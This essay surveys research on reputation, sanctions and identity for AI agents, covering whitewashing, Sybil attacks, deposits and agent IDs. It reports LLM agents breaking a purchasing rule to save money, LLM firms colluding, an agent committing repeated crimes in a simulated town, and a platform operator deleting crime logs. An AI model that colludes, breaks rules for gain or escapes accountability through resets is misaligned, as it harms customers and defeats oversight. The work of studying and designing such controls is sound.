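Feldman and Chuang also studied indirect reciprocity. In each round, one agent can give up some payoff to give another agent a larger one. Discriminating agents help those who helped someone last time, and help strangers with probability *p*. They can defeat whitewashers only if *p* is below one half, and sometimes not even then. Once the whitewashers are gone, the average payoff is proportional to *p*, so a population this wary of strangers gets less than half of what it could have. The limit of one half assumes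 that half the agents start with a good record. If all of them do, discriminating agents can sometimes defeat whitewashers with a higher *p*.

In this model, whitewashers are more likely to win when the game has more rounds, while ordinary defectors are less likely to. An ordinary defector's record gets worse as the game goes on, so fewer agents help it, but a whitewasher remains a stranger because it has no record under its new identity.

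### A market in which sellers could erase their ratings

People may not distrust strangers as much as these models require. *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems* (Wibral, 2014) tested this with 288 students in Bonn. In each of 20 rounds, a buyer with 10 units decided how many to send to a seller. The experimenter tripled the amount, and the seller decided how much to send back. The buyer then rated the seller as good, neutral or bad, and later buyers saw the totals. In one version sellers kept their ratings throughout, and in another they could erase them before any round and appear as a "new player". A third version had no ratings. A few real newcomers joined in rounds 4, 8 and 13, so buyers could not be sure whether a "new player" was a newcomer or a seller who had erased their ratings.

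| Version | Average amount sent | Buyers' average return |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ratings | 7.04 | 61% |
| Ratings that sellers could erase | 6.00 | 36% |
| No ratings | 5.16 | 16% |

Erasable ratings probably worked better than no ratings, though the evidence is only suggestive. Making ratings erasable lowered buyers' average earnings from 14.5 to 12.3 units a round but left sellers' earnings about the same.

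Sellers used the option to erase their record much as theory predicts, and 86 per cent of those with one more bad rating than good did so. As a result, about nine in ten sellers who appeared to be new had erased an earlier record. Buyers made an average return of 40 per cent when they dealt with true newcomers and lost 10 per cent when they dealt with sellers who had erased their record.

Buyers became more cautious with new sellers when ratings could be erased, but not enough to deter cheating. They sent new sellers 4.9 units on average, compared with 7.4 when ratings were permanent. A seller with one more bad rating than good received only 3.3, so a seller with that record gained immediately by erasing it. When sellers could erase their ratings, those who collected more bad ratings than good earned 20.7 units a round, while those with mostly good ratings earned 18.4. When ratings were permanent,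 the two groups' earnings did not differ significantly. Honest newcomers also lost business because buyers trusted all new sellers less.

With only eight sessions per version, the difference in the amounts sent is barely distinguishable from chance. But Wibral found the same pattern in a simpler game with 96 other participants. Buyers in that game accepted 96 per cent of offers from new sellers when histories were permanent and 52 per cent when sellers could erase them.

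This market kept going partly because some sellers were honest without any incentive. In the last round, when ratings no longer mattered, 11 of the 34 sellers who received anything gave the buyer a return of at least 50 per cent. A market of agents that whitewash whenever doing so is profitable would need higher dues than this one.

### Many identities at the same time

A whitewasher uses one identity after another, whereas an actor carrying out a Sybil attack holds many at once. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to certify identities, these attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having equal computing resources.

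An actor with several identities can interfere with punishment by having them praise each other, outvote honest members or accuse a rival together. In the simplest system that Ye and Steinhardt tested, one report was enough to remove an agent. Requiring five reports would protect agents from a malicious accuser with one identity, but not from one with five. If newcomers only have to wait before others trust them, an actor can also prepare its escape by registering spare identities early and leaving them idle until it needs one. Requiring newcomers to earn trust through actual dealings works better.

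Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a large class of formulas cannot pick out the false praise. According to Traupman's summary of the result, any symmetric system is open to Sybil attacks in theory. A system is symmetric if it computes reputations only from the pattern of who rated whom, so that swapping the members' names changes nothing.

An agent can exploit a symmetric formula by copying the whole network. Suppose A creates a fake counterpart for every member and has the fakes rate each other exactly as the real members do. The network now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric formula uses only the pattern of ratings, so it must give the fake copy of the most trusted member the same score as the original. The attack assumes that A can create unlimited names and ratings between them. A fee for each name or transaction would make it expensive,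 though still possible.

The result does not cover asymmetric systems, which measure reputation from a particular starting point, such as the agent deciding whom to trust. According to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Cheng and Friedman showed that some of these resist Sybil attacks. One approach treats trust as a flow through the network, in which each past dealing can carry only a limited amount. Suppose honest agents have extended a total of 5 units of trust to agent A. Trust can reach A's fake identities only through A's own dealings, so none can score above 5, however many A creates.

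But if the system computes each score separately, every fake name can score as high as 5. A could then cheat under one fake name after another, using the same 5 units of trust each time, unless the system also lowered A's own score. Limiting how much trust an actor can gain from false names is therefore easier than holding it accountable for what it does under them.

### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

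A defector in the prisoner's dilemma gains one point whether it has a spotless record or none, but in a market, a trusted agent handles more business and can steal more. Gatta and colleagues use a model of an agent that can cheat and restart to show that this difference changes the effect of reputation.

The agent's reputation has two parts, each between 0 and 1. Its level measures how good its ratings are, and its maturity measures how much recent activity they are based on. In the numerical version of the model, the volume of business is the square root of level times maturity. An agent with 0.9 for both attracts a volume of 0.9, but one with the same level and a maturity of 0.01 attracts less than 0.1, because customers discount good ratings when there are very few of them.

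In each period, the agent either works honestly or steals from its customers. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on its volume and can spend some of that fee on better service, which improves its later ratings. If it steals, it takes a large share of the money customers have entrusted to it, pays the cost of restarting, and continues with whatever business it can attract under its new name.

The condition for honesty is simplest when each period changes the reputation very little. Let *v* be the present volume, *f* the fee per unit, θ the share that the agent can steal, *k* the cost of restarting, *v*₀ the volume under a new name and β the agent's discount factor. If the agent would work honestly after a restart, it has no reason to cash in as long as

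*fv*/(1 − β) ≥ θ*v* − *k* + β*fv*₀/(1 − β).

The left side is the value of working honestly from now on. The right side is the stolen money, less the restart cost, plus the value of working under the new name. A good reputation brings a higher volume of work, which raises both sides because the agent has more to lose by cheating and more to steal. If *f*/(1 − β) is larger than θ, future fees grow faster with volume than the amount the agent can steal, so a better reputation makes cheating less attractive. If it is smaller, the agents with the best reputations have the strongest reason to cheat.

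Gatta and colleagues set the fee at 6 per cent, the share the agent can steal at 70 per cent, the cost of restarting at 0.05 and the volume a new name attracts at 0.01. At β = 0.9, future fees are worth 0.6 per unit of volume, less than the 0.7 the agent can steal, so it stays honest only up to a volume of about 0.446 and steals above that. At β = 0.95, future fees are worth 1.2 per unit, and the agent stays honest at every volume.

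Making new names less attractive would hardly help at β = 0.9. The formula assumes that reputations barely change, so the agent could hardly rebuild its business after a restart, and its work under the new name is worth only about 0.005. Dues for newcomers cannot deter the agent, because the theft is worth more to it than the work it gives up, even if it never comes back.

### Deposits, and what they cost honest agents

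A deposit penalises an offender even if the offender never returns. In the model, the agent sets aside a share of its volume and forfeits it if it cheats. Honest agents lose the income that the money could have earned elsewhere. The table assumes β = 0.9 and lost income of 3 per cent of the deposit per period. A deposit of 10 per cent of the volume then makes honesty the better choice throughout.

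| Volume of business | Honest, no deposit | Cashing in, no deposit | Honest, 10% deposit | Cashing in, 10% deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.114 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.305 | 0.285 | 0.255 |
| 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.655 | 0.570 | 0.555 |

The deposit takes 5 per cent of an honest agent's fee income, even if the agent would never have cheated. It also weakens the incentive to provide good service, because the extra business that good service attracts earns the agent less. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger deposit never raises an honest agent's effort and can lower it. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, which is about 8 per cent with these numbers.

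At high volumes, a deposit can increase the temptation to cheat if the income an agent forgoes on each unit of deposit exceeds 1 − β, because the lost future income then outweighs the threatened penalty. Within the limits of the simplified model, this never turns an honest agent into a cheat. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens if the deposit costs an agent more than the agent earns in fees. They suggest paying interest on deposits or accepting assets that have few other uses.

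Gatta and colleagues compared offenders that had to start again under a new name with offenders that kept the old name and a lower score. Cheating was generally worthwhile in more situations when offenders could keep their name. Suppose the latest rating counts for a tenth of the score. An agent with 0.9 for both level and maturity that cheats and receives the worst possible rating drops to a level of 0.81 and loses only about 5 per cent of its business. It has no need to take a new name, because its long record protects it better than a new name would. A rating system that averages a serious offence into hundreds of good reviews therefore punishes the offender less than making it start again under a new name would.

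These results come from a model that Gatta and colleagues have not tested on a real market. The model assumes that an agent forfeits its deposit if and only if it cheats. In practice, somebody has to decide whether an agent cheated or merely failed, and each wrongful forfeit is a further cost to honest agents. The model also assumes that whoever chooses the agent's actions cares about future income, which is reasonable for an operator but much less certain for a language model acting on its own.

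## Whether a sanction changes the agent that receives it

A fine or a lost deposit deters an agent only if whatever chooses its actions takes the loss into account. A language-model agent might ignore a fine, or have no record of it in the next conversation. The same penalty could still reduce offences by removing the agent's access to a market, or by leading its operator to replace it.

### Four routes from a penalty to fewer offences

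Suppose agent A sells goods on a marketplace that punishes sellers for faulty deliveries. A may read the rules, conclude that it would lose more by cheating than it would gain, and deliver good products. This is anticipation, and it works on agents that nobody has ever punished. If A cheats anyway and pays a fine, learning may make it cheat less afterwards, either because it remembers the fine or because training adjusts its weights.

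The marketplace could also suspend A's account for a week. This would stop A from selling anything faulty that week, even if A would still do so given the chance. A's operator may notice the fines and switch to an agent that does not cheat, or a developer may abandon that version of the model. This is selection, which can reduce cheating even if no agent changes its behaviour.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists several sanctions for AI agents. Lower rewards teach agents that are still in training. Taking away tools, communication channels or shared memory partly disables an agent, and excluding it from the network disables it completely. Any of these sanctions can also deter an agent that knows about it beforehand.

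Each kind of reset blocks different routes.

| Reset | Anticipation | Learning | Disabling | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode reset | Fails if the penalty would come after the reset | Lost from memory, but training can preserve it | Usually ends with the episode | Works if the operator keeps the results |
| Respawn | Works if others recognise the agent | Works | Ends when the agent returns | Works |
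| Replacement | Fails if the agent expects to leave first and does not care about its successor | Lost unless the successor inherits it | Can only restrict the successor | Works only if the successor behaves differently |
| Memory wipe or fresh instance | Works if the prompt or weights carry the threat | Lost from memory | Works | Works |
| Change of identity | Fails if a new name is cheap | Works for penalties already received | Fails unless it covers the operator | Works for the operator, but outsiders lose track |

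A memory wipe therefore undoes only some of the effects of punishment. It removes what the agent learned from being punished, but a warning in the prompt, a suspended account and an operator's decision to retire the agent all remain in place.

### Threats that a fresh instance can read

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether language models respond to penalties they have only read about. Twelve models each acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a toner cartridge supplier. A state regulation required large purchases to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost the company an extra $2,400.

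The prompt mentioned either no penalty, a $2,400 fine with an unlikely audit, a $4,800 fine with a possible audit, or a $7,200 fine with a likely audit. An agent that cared only about expected cost would break the rule under the $2,400 fine, because it would save $2,400 for certain and only risk losing the same amount. Under the $7,200 fine, it would obey if it thought the chance of being fined was above one in three.

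When the prompt stated the rule as a command, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time with no penalty, 34 per cent of the time with the smallest fine, and every time with the largest. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash always complied with the command, with or without the small fine. For some models, then, a small fine leads to less compliance than no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this result with a study by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which more parents collected their children late from daycare once there was a fine for it.

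Telling a model that another company had been punished could be more effective than only threatening punishment. Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 per cent of the time when the prompt stated the rule neutrally and mentioned only the small fine, and 92 per cent of the time after it read that a peer company had been fined. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 12 to 80 per cent, while GLM 4.7 Flash hardly changed. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials and could be off by about ten percentage points, but the largest changes are far bigger than that.

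None of these agents remembered being punished, and the company would have paid the fine. They evidently took the fine into account because they were working for the company. An agent can therefore anticipate a penalty without remembering or suffering one, as long as it can read about the penalty and the penalty would set back something it is trying to achieve. But other instructions can easily outweigh the threat. With the neutral wording and the small fine, mentioning an urgent deadline cut compliance to 9 per cent or less in every model.

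### Sanctions in a simulated town

Nobody carried out the threat in the purchasing experiment, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues did carry out theirs in a simulated town where ten agents each took one turn per game hour. The agents could move, talk, work and vote, and four criminal tools let them punch, intimidate or rob each other and set fire to buildings. The team registered its hypotheses before each of its four studies, which had 79 runs in total. Every agent used the same Grok model, which the researchers chose as the hardest case.

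They compared two ways of controlling crime. With prevention, software checked every action before it took effect and blocked all four criminal tools. With sanctions, the crime took effect and a victim or witness could report it. In versions that relied on witnesses, a report succeeded with a fixed probability based on Australian police figures, such as 30 per cent for a punch. In the others, a signed record of every action proved any report of a real crime. The second study gave these totals over five runs each.

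| Rules | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Sanctions, with witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Sanctions, with a shared record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anchor, one of the ten agents, committed most of the crimes. Agents rarely reported crimes, because they had to walk to the police station to do so, so Study 3 let them report from anywhere. With the shared record, 36 of 39 reports (92 per cent) were now proved, compared with 21 of 50 (42 per cent) with witnesses. There were 118 crimes with the record and 154 with witnesses.

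Anchor committed 233 of these 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, the offender typically committed its next crime one game hour later, about as soon as it could act again. Only eight sanctions were followed by no further crime from the same agent, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run. Criminals also committed 32 crimes in revenge against agents that had reported them.

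Anchor kept causing conflict even though sanctions took away its Influence, a score that raised an agent's pay for work. A reset can't explain this, because Anchor's name and record persisted and it could read about its sanctions. But its profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict.

Another possible explanation is that offenders gained more Influence from crime than they could expect to lose. Intimidating someone earned 80 points of Influence, and a proven report took 210 from the offender. Since agents reported about a third of crimes, the expected penalty was about 69 points even if every report was proven. An agent that cared only about Influence would therefore have carried on too. Agents would have had to report 38 per cent of crimes for intimidation to stop producing a net gain on average.

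I think indifference better explains Anchor's behavior. The second study also included versions in which Influence had no effect, and crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three. If Anchor was not committing crimes for the sake of Influence, a larger deduction would probably not have stopped it.

In Study 3, by contrast, the other nine agents committed fewer crimes with the shared record (11) than with witnesses (28). They received only three sanctions, so few of them can have learned from being punished. If the difference is real, the agents more likely anticipated punishment, since the prompt for the shared record stated that a reported crime was always proven. Hyland-Wood and colleagues could not separate the effect of this statement from the effect of the proof itself. Chance could also have produced the difference, since each version had five runs and the results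 varied widely between them.

The study is a narrow test of punishment, dominated by one agent whose instructions favoured crime. The researchers also had a stake in the result, since two of them designed the protocol behind the shared record and all three designed the system of rules that blocks actions.

### What prevention can and cannot replace

No crimes occurred in any of the eight prevention runs in the first two studies, because the software was designed to block them. It blocked 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor. For the same reason, prevention works on agents that forget, change their names or do not care about penalties.

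But it covers only the actions that somebody has thought to forbid. In one version, the software allowed a limited number of each type of crime, and in one run the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and turned to punching. The software also could not detect lies or insults in permitted messages.

Prevention also depends on an honest gatekeeper. In the fourth study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the platform. When that organisation cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its agent Anchor and deleted them from the log. It upheld none of the 42 complaints about its agents, but all 55 false reports it filed against other organisations' agents. When every organisation had to check the others' actions itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions. The cheating was scripted, so these results mostly confirm that the rules worked as designed.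 Less predictably, the agents kept filing complaints that never succeeded, and none proposed expelling an agent of the cheating organisation.

### Penalties that hit what the agent wants

Fines had a much larger effect when they directly set back an agent's goal. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two language-model firms repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce. Their goal was profit, which they could raise at customers' expense if each dominated the market for one good. They saw the previous 30 rounds and kept notes for themselves.

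In one version, the prompt prohibited collusion. In another, a program looked for signs of it in the market and responded with warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspension. Every round, both firms received a notice with their status and advice on how to recover from a penalty. The researchers ran each version 90 times, using three models alone and in pairs.

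| Version | Runs with severe collusion | Average collusion with two Grok-4 Fast firms (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 3.20 |
| Written prohibition | 44.4% | 2.40 |
| Monitoring and sanctions | 5.6% | 1.53 |

Models from the same Grok family therefore ignored sanctions when acting as Anchor but responded to them when acting as firms. The experiments differ in many ways, but the difference in goals is an obvious possible explanation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect deterrence when *pS* is at least as large as the gain from an offence, where *p* is the probability of a sanction and *S* is the loss it brings. The town did not meet this condition, because *pS* was 69 and the gain was 80. The formula also assumes that the agent values what the sanction takes away, as these firms did and Anchor apparently did not.

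The threat alone did not prevent violations, since the firms received 427 fines over the 90 runs. The firms may have responded to the fines themselves or to the advice in the notices. Separating the two effects would require sending the notices without collecting the fines.

*Position* (2026), a paper on collusion among reasoning agents, reports a weaker effect in a game where firms set prices. A language model acting as a warden imposed fines, but collusion changed little and sometimes did not fall at all. The fines came to only a few per cent of total profits, so they may have been too small.

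The results can be worse still when agents punish each other. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the four-player public goods game with small open-weight models. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, by as much as 53 per cent of the endowment. This may be because the models punished the wrong players, since Teo found that some Qwen models punished the more generous ones. Punishment gives an agent no reason to contribute more if it loses tokens however much it contributes.

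### The argument that reputation needs a different kind of subject

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that punishing language-model agents through their reputations cannot work, because of what these agents are. In their account, others observe an agent, reward or punish it, and combine their judgements into a reputation, which determines who will trust the agent with more work. A bad reputation therefore penalises the agent as well as informing others, and the penalty is supposed to make the agent behave better.

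This feedback loop depends on eight conditions. An agent must keep its identity, behave much as it did before, and deal with the same community repeatedly. Both the agent and the community must remember what happened. Others must be able to observe how the agent behaves and learn from what happens to it. A bad reputation must disadvantage the agent, and so must taking a new identity.

Hu and colleagues cite a result by Nowak and Sigmund that indirect reciprocity can last only if the probability of knowing a recipient's reputation exceeds the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. If the helper loses 1 point and the recipient gains 2, agents must know the reputations of more than half of those they meet.

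People roughly meet all eight conditions, according to Hu and colleagues, because each person has a single body that lasts, suffers and cannot be copied. Language-model agents differ in four respects:

- An agent is a combination of a model, a prompt, tools and a memory, and its operator can change any of them without changing its name.
- Its character depends on its prompt and can drift during a conversation.
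- Its memory is separate from its weights, so someone can delete or edit it.
- Anyone with access to its components can copy it.

The title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct identity states and gaps in memory. Courts still disagree about how to assign responsibility in such cases. Hu and colleagues consider AI agents a harder case because, unlike these identity states, the agents don't share a body.

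The "virtual jail" thought experiment is meant to show why punishing an AI agent would fail. Someone writes into an agent's context that it has served a sentence for misconduct. The agent may express remorse and promise to reform, but the lesson disappears when the context does. On the same view, punishment also fails to achieve its four traditional aims. The agent cannot be deterred because it carries no fear from one session to the next. Retribution is pointless if the agent cannot suffer. Locking it away is futile because an identical copy can replace it within seconds, and it cannot reform through experience because its weights stay fixed.

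They conclude that designers should restrict agents before they act, much as the town's software did. They suggest tying each agent's identity to its exact configuration, monitoring it continuously, and cutting off its access automatically when it deviates from its declared behaviour.

Hu and colleagues also answer several objections. Companies have reputations but no bodies, yet the people behind them can lose money, jobs or their freedom. Better training may make an agent's character steadier, but an operator can still replace or copy the agent. Agents that kept learning would remember more, but their behaviour would also keep changing, so their past would be a poorer guide to their future behaviour. Although human identity changes too, nobody can copy a person, run the copies in parallel or restore an earlier version.

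### Responding to a sanction without suffering

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that deterrence requires suffering. Hu and colleagues support it with evidence that social exclusion activates some of the same brain regions as physical pain. That may explain why people respond to a bad reputation, but it doesn't show whether an agent could respond for another reason. Arbel and colleagues argue that a competent agent, conscious or not, will refrain from an offence if the sanction would, on balance, impede its goal.

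The experiments support this for some agents. The purchasing assistants took a fine into account even though they could not feel it, and several complied more after reading about another company's fine. This result also counts against Hu and colleagues' claim that agents cannot learn from what happens to others. An agent's own memory of a punishment can vanish, as they say, but the marketplace or the operator can put the record back into its prompt.

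*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly states that a sanction after the event has no demonstrated effect on an agent's next act. This fits Anchor but is too strong as a general claim, because the firms colluded much less under sanctions. Whether an agent responds seems to depend on its goal, which the operator largely decides, and on the size of the penalty.

### Making the operator pay

A group does not have to reform an agent if it can penalize the operator for what the agent does. Hu and colleagues accept that this works while the operator is easy to find, but they expect it to become harder as agents delegate to other agents, because the person blamed may have had little control. It fails when nobody is responsible for the agent, as when an agent has been abandoned but is still running, or when it pays for its own computing.

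According to a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the law has treated some nonhuman entities as persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. In each case it has acted through human officeholders whom it could find, question and replace, but some AI agents have no such officeholder.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and identifiable humans own. It could own property and be sued, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate that traces back to the company. The agents running it would need its money and computing power for their own goals, so a fine would set those goals back. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) reports that Argentina's government sent Congress a bill in May 2026 for companies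 run entirely by AI agents.

Hu and colleagues object that an A-corp changes who is liable without making the agent itself accountable. This objection matters if the aim is to give the agent a meaningful reputation, but to reduce offences it is enough that the owner has a reason to supervise the agent or stop using it.

### Removing offenders that never learn

Selection does not depend on the offender's response. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists modifying or destroying agents among possible legal sanctions, and either would have worked on Anchor.

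The rates from Study 3 give an idea of how fast selection could be. About 31 per cent of crimes led to a sanction with the shared record, and 14 per cent with witnesses. Suppose half of an operator's agents offend once a week, whether or not they are sanctioned. Each week, the operator replaces every sanctioned agent with a copy of one of the rest, including offenders that escaped detection. Offenders would fall to about a tenth of the agents in six weeks with the shared record and in about 15 weeks with witnesses, even though no agent had learned anything.

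Deleting a single instance is futile because the agent can be copied, but copying also means that an operator who retires or retrains a faulty configuration corrects every future copy at once. No court can do this with people. The operator has reason to do it only if it loses more from sanctions than it gains from offences. Otherwise, like the cheating host in the town, it would keep its offenders and copy them.

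### Which premises depend on the deployment

| Premise | Today's agents | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| An operator can change the parts behind a name | True | Tying the name to a configuration, or judging the operator instead |
| An agent's character is unstable | True to a degree that varies between models | The choice of model, prompt and training |
| An agent can lose its memory | True | An outside record that the agent reads before it acts |
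| Copies are cheap | True of software in general | Limits or deposits for each operator |
| Agents do not respond to sanctions | True of some, false of others | Larger penalties that set back the agent's goal |
| Nobody can answer for the agent | False where the operator is known | Compulsory registration or ownership |

The first four premises describe how developers build agents today. Hu and colleagues are right that a rating tied only to an agent's name is weak evidence of how it will behave. The last two premises depend much more on the deployment. An agent that pursues profit for a known company can respond to a fine, and so can the company. An abandoned agent with a goal like Anchor's would not respond to the threat of a penalty or learn from one, and no operator would replace it. Others could still reject its actions or cut off its access.

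## Institutions that enforce cooperation across resets

Agents that forget the past, or expect to leave soon, may still cooperate if an institution makes defection unprofitable in the present encounter. For instance, a mediator can choose moves for agents that delegate to it, and an enforced contract can make a defector compensate its victim immediately. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared both institutions with repeated play and reputation systems.

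The experiments used six language models released in 2024 and 2025, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game with three players, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected; if only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the cooperator 0. Their instructions were to maximise their own points. In the table, 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

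| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
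| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

### How the mechanisms work

With repetition, the same agents keep playing each other and see the last three rounds. The prompt gives each round an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. An agent can therefore answer defection with defection, as in the theory of repeated games.

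In the reputation systems, agents get new partners at random every round. The simpler system shows what a partner did in its last three rounds. The fuller one also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, which should help agents tell a free-rider from an agent that refused to cooperate with one.

In mediation, each agent proposes a rule for a mediator, the agents vote, and the winning rule becomes public. Each agent then either delegates its move to the mediator or moves for itself. A good rule for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both agents delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. If agent B delegates, agent A earns 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 otherwise. If B does not delegate, the mediator defects for A, which is A's best move anyway. A therefore never does worse by delegating, even if it knows nothing about B and will never meet it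 again.

Contracts also begin with proposals and a vote, but every agent must then accept the winning contract before it takes effect. For example, a contract might make a defector transfer 2 points to the other player. A lone defector then ends with 1 point instead of 3, and the other player with 2 instead of 0. If both defect, the transfers cancel and each ends with 1. Each player therefore earns one point more by cooperating, whatever the other does.

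Tewolde and colleagues proved that rational agents can sustain full cooperation under repetition, the fuller reputation system, mediation or contracts. For the mechanisms that depend on later rounds, this requires that another round be likely enough. Universal defection also remains stable under all four. The differences in the table therefore depend on how well the models used the mechanisms.

GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still randomised to stay unpredictable. Contracts were easier to follow once the agents had agreed on one, but for most models, only 50 to 67 per cent of the contracts they proposed for the trust game would have made cooperation stable.

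The last column shows what happens if users switch to the models that score best. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of all six models and repeatedly increased the shares of those that earned more, over 1,000 steps. Cooperation became almost universal with repetition, mediators or contracts, and nearly vanished without a mechanism. An operator can therefore strengthen cooperation by keeping its highest earners if the rules are good, but doing so could favour free-riders in Huynh and colleagues' simulation, which had no such rules. Tewolde and colleagues calculated the changes in shares from games already played. This method does not work for the reputation systems, because each result there depends on many changing partners.

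Nobody reset or replaced an agent during these games, so any conclusion about resets is an inference. The inference is strongest for mediators and contracts, because agents played those games only once and had no earlier rounds to remember. But someone has to keep the mediator running and collect the contract payments, and an agent that disappears before paying escapes the contract unless it left a deposit.

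### Why changing partners hurt

Agents had the same chance of another round under repetition and reputation, but they cooperated much less under reputation, where their partners changed. One reason is that they gained little from a good record. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, and they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had just defected.

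In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except the two Gemini models already defected 50 to 100 per cent of the time. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions in 58 per cent of decisions under the reputation systems, but did not appeal to reciprocity. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that free-riding may seem easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few defectors can spoil encounters for many agents.

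Giving agents more information made the results worse, although it should have helped them judge whether a past defection was justified. In a further test with the prisoner's dilemma, the reputation systems worked better when histories were shorter and, contrary to the theory, when another round was less likely.

Replacing agents or giving them new names also fills a group with strangers. These results suggest that a public record will not restore cooperation by itself, even if it survives every reset, because agents must also reward others for having good records.

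### What an identifier follows

A record needs an identifier that links it to what it describes. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose identifiers for individual instances, much as a tail number identifies one aircraft rather than a model of aircraft. An instance here is roughly one user's continuous chat session, and even regenerating a response creates a new instance.

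This precision helps an investigator tell which of many identical agents caused an incident. But an identifier for one session is little use for punishment once that session ends. Chan and colleagues therefore let an ID include or link to other information, such as past incidents involving the same user or the same version of the system. An ID can also record which instance created the agent, so the creator cannot hide its part in a scheme by passing the work to sub-agents.

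Others can rely on an ID only if it is hard to alter in transit, forge, or attach to the wrong instance. Encrypted connections and digital signatures protect against alteration and forgery. Attaching a genuine ID to the wrong instance would let an offender use another instance's clean record, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that IDs can be stolen.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are meaningful within one domain, from global ones, which work across the internet. An agent with only a local identifier can leave a bad record behind by moving to another marketplace.

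Identifying the model does not solve the problem. A hash of an agent's weights, which is a short code computed from the weights file, shows which weights the agent runs on. But *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release share this hash. A penalty attached to it would affect every user of that release. An operator could also avoid the penalty by slightly retraining the model, which would change the hash.

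| What the identifier follows | What it can establish | What slips through |
|---|---|---|
| A name | Which account acted | A new name, or a different model behind the old one |
| A wallet | Where the money went | A new wallet |
| An instance | Which session acted | The next session, unless the ID links the two |
| A configuration | Which weights or settings the agent used | A small change to them; innocent copies share the blame |
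| A person or company | Who must answer for the agent | A stolen credential or a front man |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends both persistent IDs that distinguish identical agents and links to the people or organisations they act for. It also advises deciding in advance who is accountable, because investigators may never be able to trace a harm to a single agent. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to know whether such schemes would work at scale.

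### A public registry and its ratings

One identity system already in use is ERC-8004, launched in January 2026. It is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single organisation controls. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May. Depending on the blockchain, only 3 to 15 per cent had a valid registration file that listed a service.

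The standard has separate registries for identities, ratings and independent checks of agents' work. An identity is a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent. The owner can transfer the token, so a buyer can acquire a good reputation it did not earn. The owner can also change the file to put a different agent behind the same number. The payment wallet is no more permanent, because the owner can replace it and transferring the token clears it. The standard does not prevent an owner with a bad record from registering again.

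The standard's ratings are equally weak. Anyone except an agent's owner and authorised operators can rate it, even without having dealt with it. A rating typically cost $0.055 on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The standard also sets no rating scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

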